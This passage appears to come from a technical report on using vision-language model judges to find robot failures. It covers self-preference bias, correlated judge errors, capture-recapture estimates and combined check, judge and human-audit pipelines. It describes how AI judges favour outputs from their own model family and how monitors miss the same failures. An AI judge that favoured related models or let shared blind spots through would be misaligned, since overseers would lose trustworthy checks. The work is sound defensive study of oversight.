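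The evidence that judges favour similar models comes mainly from language models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

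A judge may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) argues that many earlier measurements don't separate this explanation from bias. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that adjusts for quality and still finds a bias towards the judge's family.

The bias varies from model to model. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this sort among its frontier judges. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that also take images, reports that every judge tested favoured its own outputs, though GPT-4o did so only slightly. In nine of 12 pairings among the Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model.

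None of these studies concerns robots, and there appears to be no published test of whether a judge overlooks more failures when the policy shares its pretraining. The language results may not apply to robots, because a judge can recognise a familiar style in a written answer but not in a robot's movement. Many robot failures also come from imprecise control rather than from how the policy reads the scene.

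Shared pretraining should matter most when the policy misreads the instruction or picks the wrong object. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges mostly catch wrong objects, which is mild evidence against a large effect. But they did not pair judges with policies from the same base model.

A direct test would need two base models, A and B, with a policy and a judge built from each. Let m(J, P) be the share of policy P's failures that judge J passes. The quantity of interest is

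[ m(J_A, P_A) − m(J_B, P_A) ] − [ m(J_A, P_B) − m(J_B, P_B) ]

The subtraction removes most of the effect of differences in how lenient the judges are overall and how hard each policy's failures are to see. A clearly positive result would mean that judges are more lenient towards policies from their own base model.

### Which routes the evidence supports

Researchers have shown that training examples, prompts, camera views and frames affect judges' verdicts by changing them and measuring the difference. They have not yet shown that a detector misses one kind of failure because its training set lacked that kind. New robots, laboratories and image formats could instead account for much of the specialists' poor performance.

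The way training and scoring work means that judges inherit blind spots from their labels, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is. For robots, shared pretraining could plausibly pass on blind spots too, but this hasn't been demonstrated.

A developer can reduce the demonstrated effects by asking a general model an open question and showing it many frames from several cameras. Faults that labellers overlooked and errors that the judge shares with the policy would be harder to notice, because the judge's verdict would look like ordinary agreement.

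## Whether different judges miss the same failures

A second judge is useful mainly for catching failures that the first one misses. If both miss the same failures, the developer learns nothing new and may become more confident without good reason. Shared misses also affect estimates of how many failures remain unfound, because a common method calculates that number from the overlap between what two searches find.

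### What shared misses cost

Suppose that one judge misses a share m₁ of all failures and another misses a share m₂. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if a miss by one judge gives no information about the other. The share of failures that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

The first term is what two independent judges would both miss by chance, and the second is the excess over that. If each judge misses 30 of 100 failures, independent judges both miss nine on average, so the second judge catches 21 of the 30 that the first missed. At r = 0.5, they both miss 19.5 on average, and the second judge catches only about ten of the 30. At r = 1, it catches none.

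This assumes that the developer treats a rollout as suspect if either judge flags it, a rule that also increases false alarms. If two judges each reject 15% of good rollouts independently, together they reject 28%. If their false alarms are correlated, the total is lower because the judges reject more of the same rollouts.

### The overlap in FailBench

Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much the errors of their 13 detectors overlapped. For each pair, they divided the number of attempts that both detectors misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The result is 1 if the two detectors made identical errors and 0 if they shared none. The average over all 78 pairs was 0.28, and they conclude that the detectors mostly fail on different attempts.

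To interpret that figure, we need to know what independent detectors would score. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the expected overlap is

e₁e₂ / ( e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂ )

Gemini 3 Flash misjudged about 26% of the attempts and GPT-4o about 33%. If their errors were independent, both would have misjudged about 190 attempts, or 17% of those that at least one misjudged. They both misjudged roughly 270, or 26%, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.17. Most errors came from only one judge, but the two shared noticeably more than chance would produce.

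The excess of shared errors grows when more detectors are compared. The paper gives 134 as the number of attempts misclassified by "any of the top three detectors", which must mean all three, because Gemini alone made nearly 600 errors. If their errors were independent, all three would misclassify about 45 attempts. Two detectors answer "failure" to almost everything. The other eleven all misjudged the same 59 attempts, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

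Someone should watch those 59 recordings. A few may have wrong labels, because the researchers did not check every label by hand. The rest would make a good list of cases that current detectors cannot judge.

Navasardyan and colleagues also let the three strongest detectors vote. The majority scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model, at about three times the cost. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.82. On the assembly clips, the vote scored 0.55, below the 0.60 Gemini scored alone.

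A detector can have a low error overlap with Gemini and still add little when combined with it. Gemini's lowest overlap, 0.11, was with the two detectors that almost always answer "failure". Those detectors err on successes and Gemini errs mostly on failures, so they rarely make the same mistake as Gemini, but their flags give almost no information about whether the robot failed.

The overlap also combines missed failures with rejected successes, but a developer looking for missed failures needs only the first. By the estimates given earlier, Gemini passed about 430 of the 1,176 failures and Gemma about 190. Their overlap of 0.27 implies roughly 235 shared errors. Gemini rejected only about 155 successes, so at least 80 of the shared errors are failures that both judges passed. That number could be as high as 190, in which case Gemini caught none of the failures that Gemma missed. The researchers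 could settle this by computing the overlap on failures alone from their existing data.

### Why independent work fails together

Software engineers had the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems safer, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions at once and using the majority's output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

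*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main experiment, which ran it on a million random inputs.

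Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such cases if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so having the same teachers could not alone explain them.

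Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repetition, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports the original result. The researchers gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

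Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams can work independently and still fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. A randomly chosen program then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs. Two programs chosen independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs they fail together with probability

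E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence, and the excess is the variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Some excess is therefore normal even if the teams never communicate and share no particular habits.

The same holds for judges. Suppose that half of all failures are easy, so that each judge misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%. Both judges miss 30% overall. On any one recording their errors are independent, but together they miss

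½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.5² = 0.13

of all failures instead of 0.09. The correlation is 0.19, slightly more than the 0.17 for Gemini and GPT-4o. A mixture of easy and hard recordings would therefore be enough to explain what FailBench shows for that pair, without any inherited blind spot.

### More than difficulty

Question difficulty explains little of the error that judges of text share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree, which removes every link between the models' errors except difficulty. The correlation fell to 0.06.

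A standard formula converts a correlation into the number of independent votes that n judges are worth:

n / ( 1 + (n − 1) r )

For Kohli's panel of nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

Better models may share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same when models picked the better of two written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges with an 8% error rate would both be wrong on nearly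 5% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

Wrong labels could account for part of this. If the reference answer is wrong and all three models are right, the comparison counts them as sharing an error. This affects models that make few real errors the most. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they tested ten weaker judges, whose real errors far outnumber any labelling mistakes.

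They also adjusted for how hard the weaker models found each item, and the correlation among the strong models stayed almost the same. This doesn't fully rule out difficulty as the explanation, because the strong models may find different items hard than the weaker ones do. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an item that fools every current judge is difficult by definition, even if a child would get it right. For a developer, whether another kind of checker would catch the failure matters more than whether we call it difficulty or a blind spot.

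*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on images. It compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about still pictures. The correlation between models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, so choosing models from different developers helped only a little. In the largest test, all 17 models were wrong on 1.1% of the questions, and on another 2.5% the best model was right but the majority vote was wrong. Because the study used still pictures and mostly small models, these figures may not apply to large models watching robots.

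### Checkers that find different things hard

Redundancy can still help when errors are correlated. In the experiment with coding agents, single programs failed 387 times on average, and majority votes of three programs failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible trios never failed.

The gain can be larger if the checkers work in different ways. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the earlier model from writing programs to finding faults in them. If method A misses fault i with probability θ_A(i) and method B with probability θ_B(i), the chance that both miss a random fault is

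E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Using the same method twice never gives a negative covariance, but using two different methods can, if one tends to catch the faults that the other tends to miss. The pair then does better than independent checkers would.

They illustrated this with railway signalling programs containing 16 planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 others by testing the programs. Readers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers 48%, but the two groups missed different ones. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed the same fault. From these rates, the researchers calculated how many faults would remain after two checks.

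| Two checks of each program | Faults left unfound |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 20.6% |

A developer who already has one reader would therefore gain more from adding a tester than from adding a second reader, even though testers did worse on their own.

Written rules and vision-language judges seem to miss different robot failures. A force rule can catch a knock that no camera shows, and a judge may object to a pair of scissors that no rule mentions. No published work appears to measure how much their misses overlap on the same rollouts. Two general models that receive the same 32 frames differ much less in what they miss, because neither can see a fault that falls between the frames.

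Judges that are built differently may still miss the same failures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language-model judges of text with another class of model, called decision models. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

The other way to get a low correlation is to add a weak judge, since a judge that answers at random is uncorrelated with every other judge. This may not help either. The strong models tested by Hossain and colleagues had a correlation of only 0.07 with much weaker open models. Adding five of these weak models to a panel of six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

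### Estimating what nobody has found

Calculating recall requires the total number of failures, which nobody knows for unlisted ones. There are at least four ways to approach the problem.

One way is to plant failures, as in the railway experiment. A person stages or simulates faults and keeps them secret from whoever writes the rules and prompts. If a judge finds 15 of 20 planted failures, its recall on them is 0.75. If it also finds 30 genuine ones, the same recall would imply about 40 genuine failures in total. But this only works if the planted failures are as hard to find as the genuine ones. In the railway programs, the share of readers who missed a fault ranged from none to 81% depending on the fault, so the choice of faults could produce almost any recall. Planted failures, like other manufactured ones, also can't represent failures nobody has thought of.

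Free viewing, the open search described earlier by people who have not read the rules or the prompt, avoids that limit. It is the most direct measurement, but it takes a lot of time when failures are rare. If one passed rollout in 100 contains an unlisted failure, viewers must watch about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The estimate is also imprecise when viewers find few failures. If they find ten and the judge had flagged six of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Viewers who have only the judge's video will also miss some of the same failures the judge does, such as a plate cracking, which someone standing beside the robot might hear.

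Later incident reports can reveal failures that nobody noticed during testing, such as a hairline crack in a mug that starts to leak a week later. Developers who kept the recording can then check whether the judge passed it. But reports arrive late and cover only harm that somebody noticed, traced to the robot and reported. They can prove that a judge missed something, but they can't be used to calculate recall because they don't give the total number of failures.

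### Capture-recapture

The fourth method comes from biology. To estimate how many animals live in an area, researchers catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked animals in a second catch. Software engineers adopted the method for inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Each inspector counts as a catch, and a defect that two inspectors find counts as a recaptured animal.

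Suppose that one judge finds 40 types of robot failure, another finds 30, and 20 types are on both lists. The second judge found 20 of the first judge's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all types. Its 30 should then be half of the total:

N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the judges found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 types, so the estimate is that ten remain unseen.

This estimate assumes that the judges find failure types independently. If they tend to find the same types, their finds overlap more than those of independent judges with the same recall, and the estimate is too low by an amount the correlation formula gives. Each row below is consistent with the same finds of 40, 30 and 20.

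| True number of types | Types nobody found | Correlation between the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 30 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.17, like that between Gemini and GPT-4o, is enough to double the number of unseen types. That figure describes errors on individual recordings, so it is only a rough guide to how correlated the judges are in the types they miss. We can't tell from the two lists which row is true, because calculating the correlation requires the number of types both judges missed, which is unknown.

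Experience with software inspections supports this. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared several versions of the method on real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With k judges, its simplest form takes the number of types found so far and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one judge found. In the example, the two judges found 50 types, 30 of which are on only one list, so the estimate is 50 + 15 = 65. More judges would help, but nine models whose errors are as correlated as those in Kohli's panel would be a poor substitute for nine separate inspectors.

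Judges also report failures that did not happen, which can make the estimate too high. Suppose ten of the first judge's types and five of the second's are false, and each appears on only one list. Removing them leaves 30 and 25 real types, with 20 in common, and lowers the estimate from 60 to 37.5. A person therefore has to check every type against the recordings before using the formula, and decide whether types such as "bowl slips" and "bowl dropped" are the same, since merging types changes the overlap.

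Even with perfect checking, the method only estimates the number of failure types that the judges had some chance of finding. Suppose the robot also causes 25 types that the video doesn't show, such as overloading a joint or cracking the underside of a plate. Two judges that see only the video will still find 40 and 30 types, with 20 in common, and the estimate will still be 60. Adding more video judges would not reveal the other 25 types, but a force sensor or a person who picks up the plate might reveal some of them.

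## Combining cheap checks, model judges and human review

A developer with hand-written checks, a vision-language judge and a few hours of human review time must decide which rollouts to assign to each. The order matters because a failure that one stage discards never reaches the next.

Most designs use one or more of four arrangements. In the first, a check that needs little compute runs on every rollout, and the judge reviews only the rollouts it flags. In the second, the check and the judge both run on every rollout, and either can flag a failure. In the third, the judge proposes failures to be confirmed with specialised tools, such as an object tracker or a force log. In the fourth, people audit a random sample of the unflagged rollouts.

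### A worked example

Suppose a robot produces 10,000 rollouts and 200 of them contain an unlisted failure. A judge asked an open question catches 60% of the 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800. That gives 120 real failures and 490 false alarms, so human reviewers receive 610 clips, about one in five of which shows a real failure. The 9,390 rollouts that the judge passes contain the other 80 failures.

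We now add a cheap check that has no rule for these failures but flags anything unusual. We assume that it flags 70% of the 200 failures and 20% of the other rollouts, and that its errors are unrelated to the judge's. We also assume that the confirming tools reject 90% of the judge's false alarms and wrongly reject 10% of its correct ones and, for now, that people recognise every failure they watch.

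| Arrangement | Rollouts the judge reads | Clips people watch | Unlisted failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads only what the check flags | 2,100 | 182 | 84 |
| Judge reads everything, no check | 10,000 | 610 | 120 |
| Judge and check read everything, either raises an alarm | 10,000 | 2,528 | 176 |
| Judge reads everything, tools confirm | 10,000 | 157 | 108 |
| Judge reads everything, people also audit 300 passed rollouts | 10,000 | 910 | 122 or 123 |

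If the check registers a share c of the unlisted failures and the judge catches a share r of those it receives, putting the check first finds

c × r

of them. This can never exceed c. Even a perfect judge would find only 140 of the 200 here, because the other 60 would never reach it. If the check is the usual success predicate, c is zero for every unsafe success, including the swept-in bowl, and no improvement in the judge can change that.

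When either may raise an alarm, the share found is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)

or 88% in the example, and less if the two tend to miss the same failures. The price is four times as many clips for people to watch as with the judge alone.

The main reason to run a lightweight check first is to save computation. *ReAP*, a 2026 paper on runtime monitoring, notes that many vision-based monitors need far more computation than light checks at every step. But for finished rollouts the savings are small. Saurabh and colleagues put their judge's cost at about $0.03 per video and its running time at about seven seconds. At that rate, judging 10,000 rollouts would cost $300 and take about 19 hours one after another, or less if several run in parallel. Judging only the 2,100 selected by the check would save $237 but miss 36 of the 120 failures.

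Human review costs more because, at a minute a clip, a person would need about ten hours to watch 610 clips and 167 hours to watch all 10,000. For a handful of videos, Saurabh's team consider a person faster and more reliable than the judge. The cost of their judge also depends on the length of the prompt. Adding worked examples raised the input from about 7,000 tokens to 64,000, so they left them out.

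### Letting a check choose what the judge sees

A lightweight check can be learned instead of written as a list of rules. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents one, called FIDeL, that learns only what normal execution looks like.

FIDeL starts from at most a few dozen demonstrations of a task done well. An image model turns each patch of each frame into a list of numbers, and the program stores their average and spread for every moment of the task. During a rollout, it compares the current frame with each stored moment t and computes W_t, the lowest total cost of matching the frame's patches to the stored ones. The anomaly score is the cost for the best-matching moment:

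score = min_t W_t

If enough patches exceed their thresholds, the program calls the vision-language model Qwen2.5. The model receives a description of the task, the matching frame from a demonstration, the current frame and a map of the suspicious regions. It then has to identify the anomaly and classify it as harmless or a failure. A person walking past in the background should count as harmless, and a spilled cup as a failure.

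This design partly answers the objection to putting a check first, because the check can flag a failure that nobody has named. A bowl lying beside the cabinet looks unlike any demonstration, even if nobody anticipated it. But some failures contain no unusual frame. If the robot carries a bowl to the drawer and then puts it back where it started, every frame may match some moment of a demonstration. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with the example of pressing buttons in the wrong order. They also let users mask regions of the image they consider unimportant, and a failure in a masked region would never reach the judge.

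FIDeL was tested on BotFails, a set of ten household and industrial tasks performed by people using remote control, and on a soldering task performed by a learned policy. Before any threshold was applied, the anomaly score had an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering. On the more varied BotFails tasks, the stage that decides what the judge can see therefore separated normal frames from anomalous ones only moderately well.

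With the judge added, the system reportedly caught 85.8% of failures and correctly passed 74.8% of the rest. The judge removed many false alarms but also discarded a few real failures that the check had found. These rates are for single observations and don't translate directly to whole rollouts. If a person had to review every rollout with at least one flagged frame, a false-alarm rate of 25% per frame would mean reviewing nearly all rollouts.

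The detector saw no failures in advance, but its designers knew most of the failure types. The team chose the anomalies in BotFails to cover a wide range. The soldering failures, such as dropping the iron, came from the policy, and the team notes it had little control over which occurred. Soldering is therefore the better test of finding failures nobody specified, but it is only one task, and the paper doesn't report whether any of the failures surprised anyone.

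### Letting either raise an alarm

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives the fullest account of Sentinel, a 2024 monitor that runs a statistical check and a video judge side by side.

The statistic measures whether the policy keeps to its plans. A policy of the kind Sentinel monitors typically predicts its next 16 movements, carries out the first four or eight, and predicts again, so consecutive predictions overlap. The policy chooses at random among plausible movements, which means that two single predictions may differ for no important reason. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of predictions each time and measures the distance D between consecutive batches over the steps they share. It adds up these distances as the rollout proceeds:

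η = D(batch 1, batch 2) + D(batch 2, batch 3) + …

The check raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold that 95% of a set of successful rollouts stayed below. It catches a policy whose actions are inconsistent, but misses one that puts an object in the wrong place through consistent actions.

The video judge is meant to catch confident mistakes. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, receives the frames so far, a detailed description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes questions about the motion, answers them, and classifies the rollout as fine or failing. Since GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, Sentinel relies on the statistic for failures that need a quick reaction.

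The table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes wrongly flagged.

| Test | Statistic alone | Video judge alone | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures (simulated) | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
| Closing a box, lack of progress (simulated) | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object with a cloth (simulated) | 12% / 7% | 79% / 16% | 82% / 20% |
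| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

Together, the two detectors caught 96% of the failures in the second row and 82% in the third, exactly the rates expected if their misses were independent. Pairs of video judges miss the same failures more often than independence would predict. The samples are small, with only 20 rollouts for the chair, but the result fits the idea that combining checkers helps more when they work in different ways.

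False alarms add up too. For the cloth task, Agia reduced them by asking Claude the question in three ways and taking the majority answer. The pair then caught 88% of failures and wrongly flagged 11% of successes.

How much a low-compute statistic helps depends heavily on the task. Rolland and colleagues ran Sentinel's statistic on their soldering robot and got an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than guessing. They suspect that Sentinel misses failures that are visible but don't show up in the robot's own signals.

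Agia says that Sentinel detects "unknown failures", and neither of its detectors needs examples of failure. But the researchers caused the failures themselves by changing the size of the box or the position of the object or chair, and the thesis describes how the policy tends to fail in each case. They also used some of the tests to represent erratic failures or lack of progress. Agia acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure.

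A failure in these tests means an uncompleted task. A robot that closes the box but damages its lids counts as a success, so a judge that objected to the damage would be scored as raising a false alarm. When choosing the successful rollouts that set the threshold, Agia removed by hand those with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter. Otherwise that behaviour would have counted as normal. The detector needs no list of failures, but it still depended on a person noticing some.

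### Letting tools confirm what the judge proposes

A judge might report that the bowl fell before the drawer closed. In a simulator, a short program can confirm or refute this by reading the bowl's height at each step. Guan and colleagues had people do this checking for GPT-4V, and their results suggest how much precision it could add. Nobody appears to have published a robot system that does this checking with tools instead of people.

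Confirmation can only remove flags, so it can't recover failures the judge missed. It also favours failures that tools can measure. A tracker can confirm a fall, but it may not be able to confirm that a robot held out scissors the wrong way round or that a book has lost its cover. A system that discards every proposal no tool confirms will lose many of the failures the open question was meant to find. A safer design separates proposals that a measurement contradicts from those that no tool can test, and sends the second group to people.

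### Escalating when the judge is unsure

Another way to save people's time is to accept the judge's verdict when it is confident and ask a person when it isn't. This works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong.

Saurabh and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by recording the probability each model gave its own answer. The average probability for answers about whether the robot had succeeded was between 97.9% and 99.4% for GPT-4.1, depending on the task, and at least 99.99% on every task for Gemini. Yet GPT-4.1 rejected almost half of the successful runs, and Gemini passed almost half of the failed ones.

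A threshold could still work if the few less certain answers were the wrong ones. The team gave each answer an error score from 0 to 5, adding its error in grading quality to its error about success. The rank correlation between this score and the model's uncertainty would be 1 if the least certain answers were always the worst. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.05 to 0.31 for Gemini. Several of the correlations are statistically significant, but with over a thousand videos and ten runs, even a very weak one can be. The team concludes that uncertainty can't be used to predict correctness.

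Some rules for text judges choose the threshold from labelled examples and come with a statistical guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses answers that people have already marked to set an uncertainty threshold. This keeps the chance of a wrong verdict, among the cases the judge decides, below a chosen level. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case for a person. The study did not include the human review. *SCOPE* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for choosing the better of two answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then either certifies one answer from it or escalates the case.

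Suppose a judge gives each rollout a suspicion score, and a developer has nine known failures. The developer flags every rollout that scores at least as high as the lowest of the nine. If the next failure comes from the same source as those nine, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so there is a one in ten chance that it scores lowest and isn't flagged. This guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge will also flag many good rollouts.

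The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that any ordering of them is equally likely. It is also an average over all cases, so the rule may miss every failure of one rare type. The two conditions are harder to meet for unlisted failures, because the developer's nine known failures are all ones that somebody noticed, and the next may be of a kind that nobody has noticed.

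The assumption can break even without new kinds of failure. Agia proves that Sentinel's statistic wrongly flags no more than a chosen share of successes if those successes come from the same distribution as the rollouts used to set the threshold. False alarms rose significantly when the threshold was set from the policy's training demonstrations instead of its own successful rollouts. Rolland and colleagues set their thresholds from demonstrations, so their guarantee on false alarms may not hold once a policy controls the robot.

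A guarantee may also limit the wrong error rate. In the worked example, 80 of the judge's 9,390 passes are wrong, or 0.85%. This satisfies a guarantee that at most 1% of passes are wrong, even though the judge misses 40% of the unlisted failures. A program that passed all 10,000 rollouts would be wrong only 2% of the time. For rare failures, the useful guarantee is one that limits the share of failures missed, and establishing it requires a representative sample of failures. As Agia notes, a guarantee on detection would need data from unsuccessful rollouts as well as successful ones.

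### Auditing what nobody flagged

A random audit is the only one of the four arrangements that can reveal failures to which neither the checks nor the judge react. In the example, people watch 300 of the 9,390 passed rollouts, chosen at random. The number of failures they should expect to find is

300 × 80 / 9,390 ≈ 2.6

so usually two or three. That adds little to the 120 the judge found, but it lets the developer estimate how many remain. If the audit finds three, the best estimate is 3/300 of 9,390, or about 94. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from roughly 20 to 270, which puts the judge's recall somewhere between about 31% and 86%.

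If people audit 300 of the passed rollouts and find no failures, many could still remain. With 80 failures hidden among the passed rollouts, an audit of that size has about a 7% chance of missing them all. Finding none would show with 95% confidence only that no more than about 90 remain, so the judge's recall could be anything from 57% to 100%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten remain, people would have to watch about 2,400 of the passed rollouts without finding a failure.

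These figures assume that reviewers see every failure in front of them, and experts often overlook what they are not looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Eye tracking showed that most of the 83% who did not see the gorilla had looked directly at it.

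People who review robots have a different job, and there seems to be no comparable study of them. But a reviewer who has spent the morning looking for dropped objects may well fail to notice a scorched worktop in plain view. If reviewers notice only 70% of the unlisted failures they watch, the chance that the audit in the example finds none rises from 7% to about 16%, and finding none is consistent with about 130 remaining failures.

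The judge can also narrow a reviewer's attention. A reviewer who reads "the bowl slipped" before watching has a closed question to answer, as SafeStage's reviewers did, and may look for nothing else. Reviewers should therefore watch and comment before reading the judge's criticism.

A developer can also mix the 300 audited clips with the 610 flagged ones, so that reviewers don't know which are which. About 13% of the mixed clips would contain a failure, compared with less than 1% of the audited clips alone, which should help reviewers stay alert. Having a second person review the audited clips would take another five hours, at a minute each, and would show how often the first reviewer missed something.

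### Turning discoveries into permanent checks

Once people have confirmed a new failure, a developer can write a rule for it and run the rule on all 10,000 rollouts, including those the judge passed. The judge then needs to find only one instance of each type. If a type occurs in m rollouts and the judge has an independent 60% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches at least one is

1 − 0.4^m

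or 94% for three rollouts and 99% for five. A judge that misses 40% of failures could in this way lead to nearly all the recurring types.

The calculation fails if the judge misses the same types of failure every time. A judge that catches all 120 failures of some types and none of the 80 failures of other types also has 60% recall, but repetition doesn't help it find the types it misses. The developer would learn about those types only from the audit or another kind of sensor.

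Language models can help write the rules. MANGO, the system from Valle and colleagues that writes step-by-step checks from task instructions, first builds a library of simple actions such as picking up, placing and closing. It then writes a check for each action from the functions that the simulator provides, and combines them in order. For storing a bottle in a fridge, the result is

(open fridge, pick up bottle, in either order) → place bottle in fridge → close fridge

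A bottle swept inside by the closing door fails this check because the placing step must come before the closing step. At each stage, one model proposes, others criticise and another decides whether to accept the result. An ordinary program also tests whether the final checks will run.

Without that program, the share of generated checks that ran fell from 80% to 47% on the LIBERO tasks and from 93% to 4% on the humanoid tasks. But a check that runs may still test the wrong thing. When the researchers removed the stage that builds the library of simple actions, 99% of the LIBERO checks ran, mostly because the checks left out intermediate steps and tested little more than the final state, so they would have passed the swept-in bottle.

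Some errors came from the simulator's functions. One counted an object as lifted if it was above a certain height from the floor, but in some scenes the table top was higher than that, so an object resting on the table counted as lifted. The researchers found this and another faulty function only when they compared the step at which each check reported a failure with the video. The two agreed half the time before the researchers corrected both functions and 78% of the time afterward.

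A step-by-step check can also miss what happens after a step is completed. On one humanoid task, the generated checks passed 48 of 58 rollouts that the original predicate had failed. The object had reached the container, which satisfied the placing step, and then bounced out. Valle's team blame unrealistic simulator physics and consider their checks correct. But an object can also bounce out when a real robot releases it from too high, so a developer would do well to keep the original end-state predicate alongside the new check.

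MANGO writes its checks from the task instruction and has not been tried on failures that a judge discovered. To check for such a failure, a developer would have to add it to the instruction, for example by stating that the bowl must not fall on the way. The library should make this easier. On average, three or four of the original tasks were enough to generate an equivalent set of simple actions, so a new combination of known actions may need no new parts.

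Before relying on a new rule, the developer should run it on the rollout that prompted it, on other confirmed examples, and on a sample of good rollouts. People should watch some of the rollouts it flags and some that it passes. A rule for a falling bowl might also flag a robot that sets the bowl down quickly, or miss a bowl that rolls off the table.

Some of the failures discovered can't be checked with code. If a simulator has no function for a torn book cover, the developer can't write a rule about one, and on a real robot there may be no measurement to use. The developer can still name the torn cover in the judge's prompt and have the judge check every later rollout for it, as Gupta and colleagues did with the failure types their system found.
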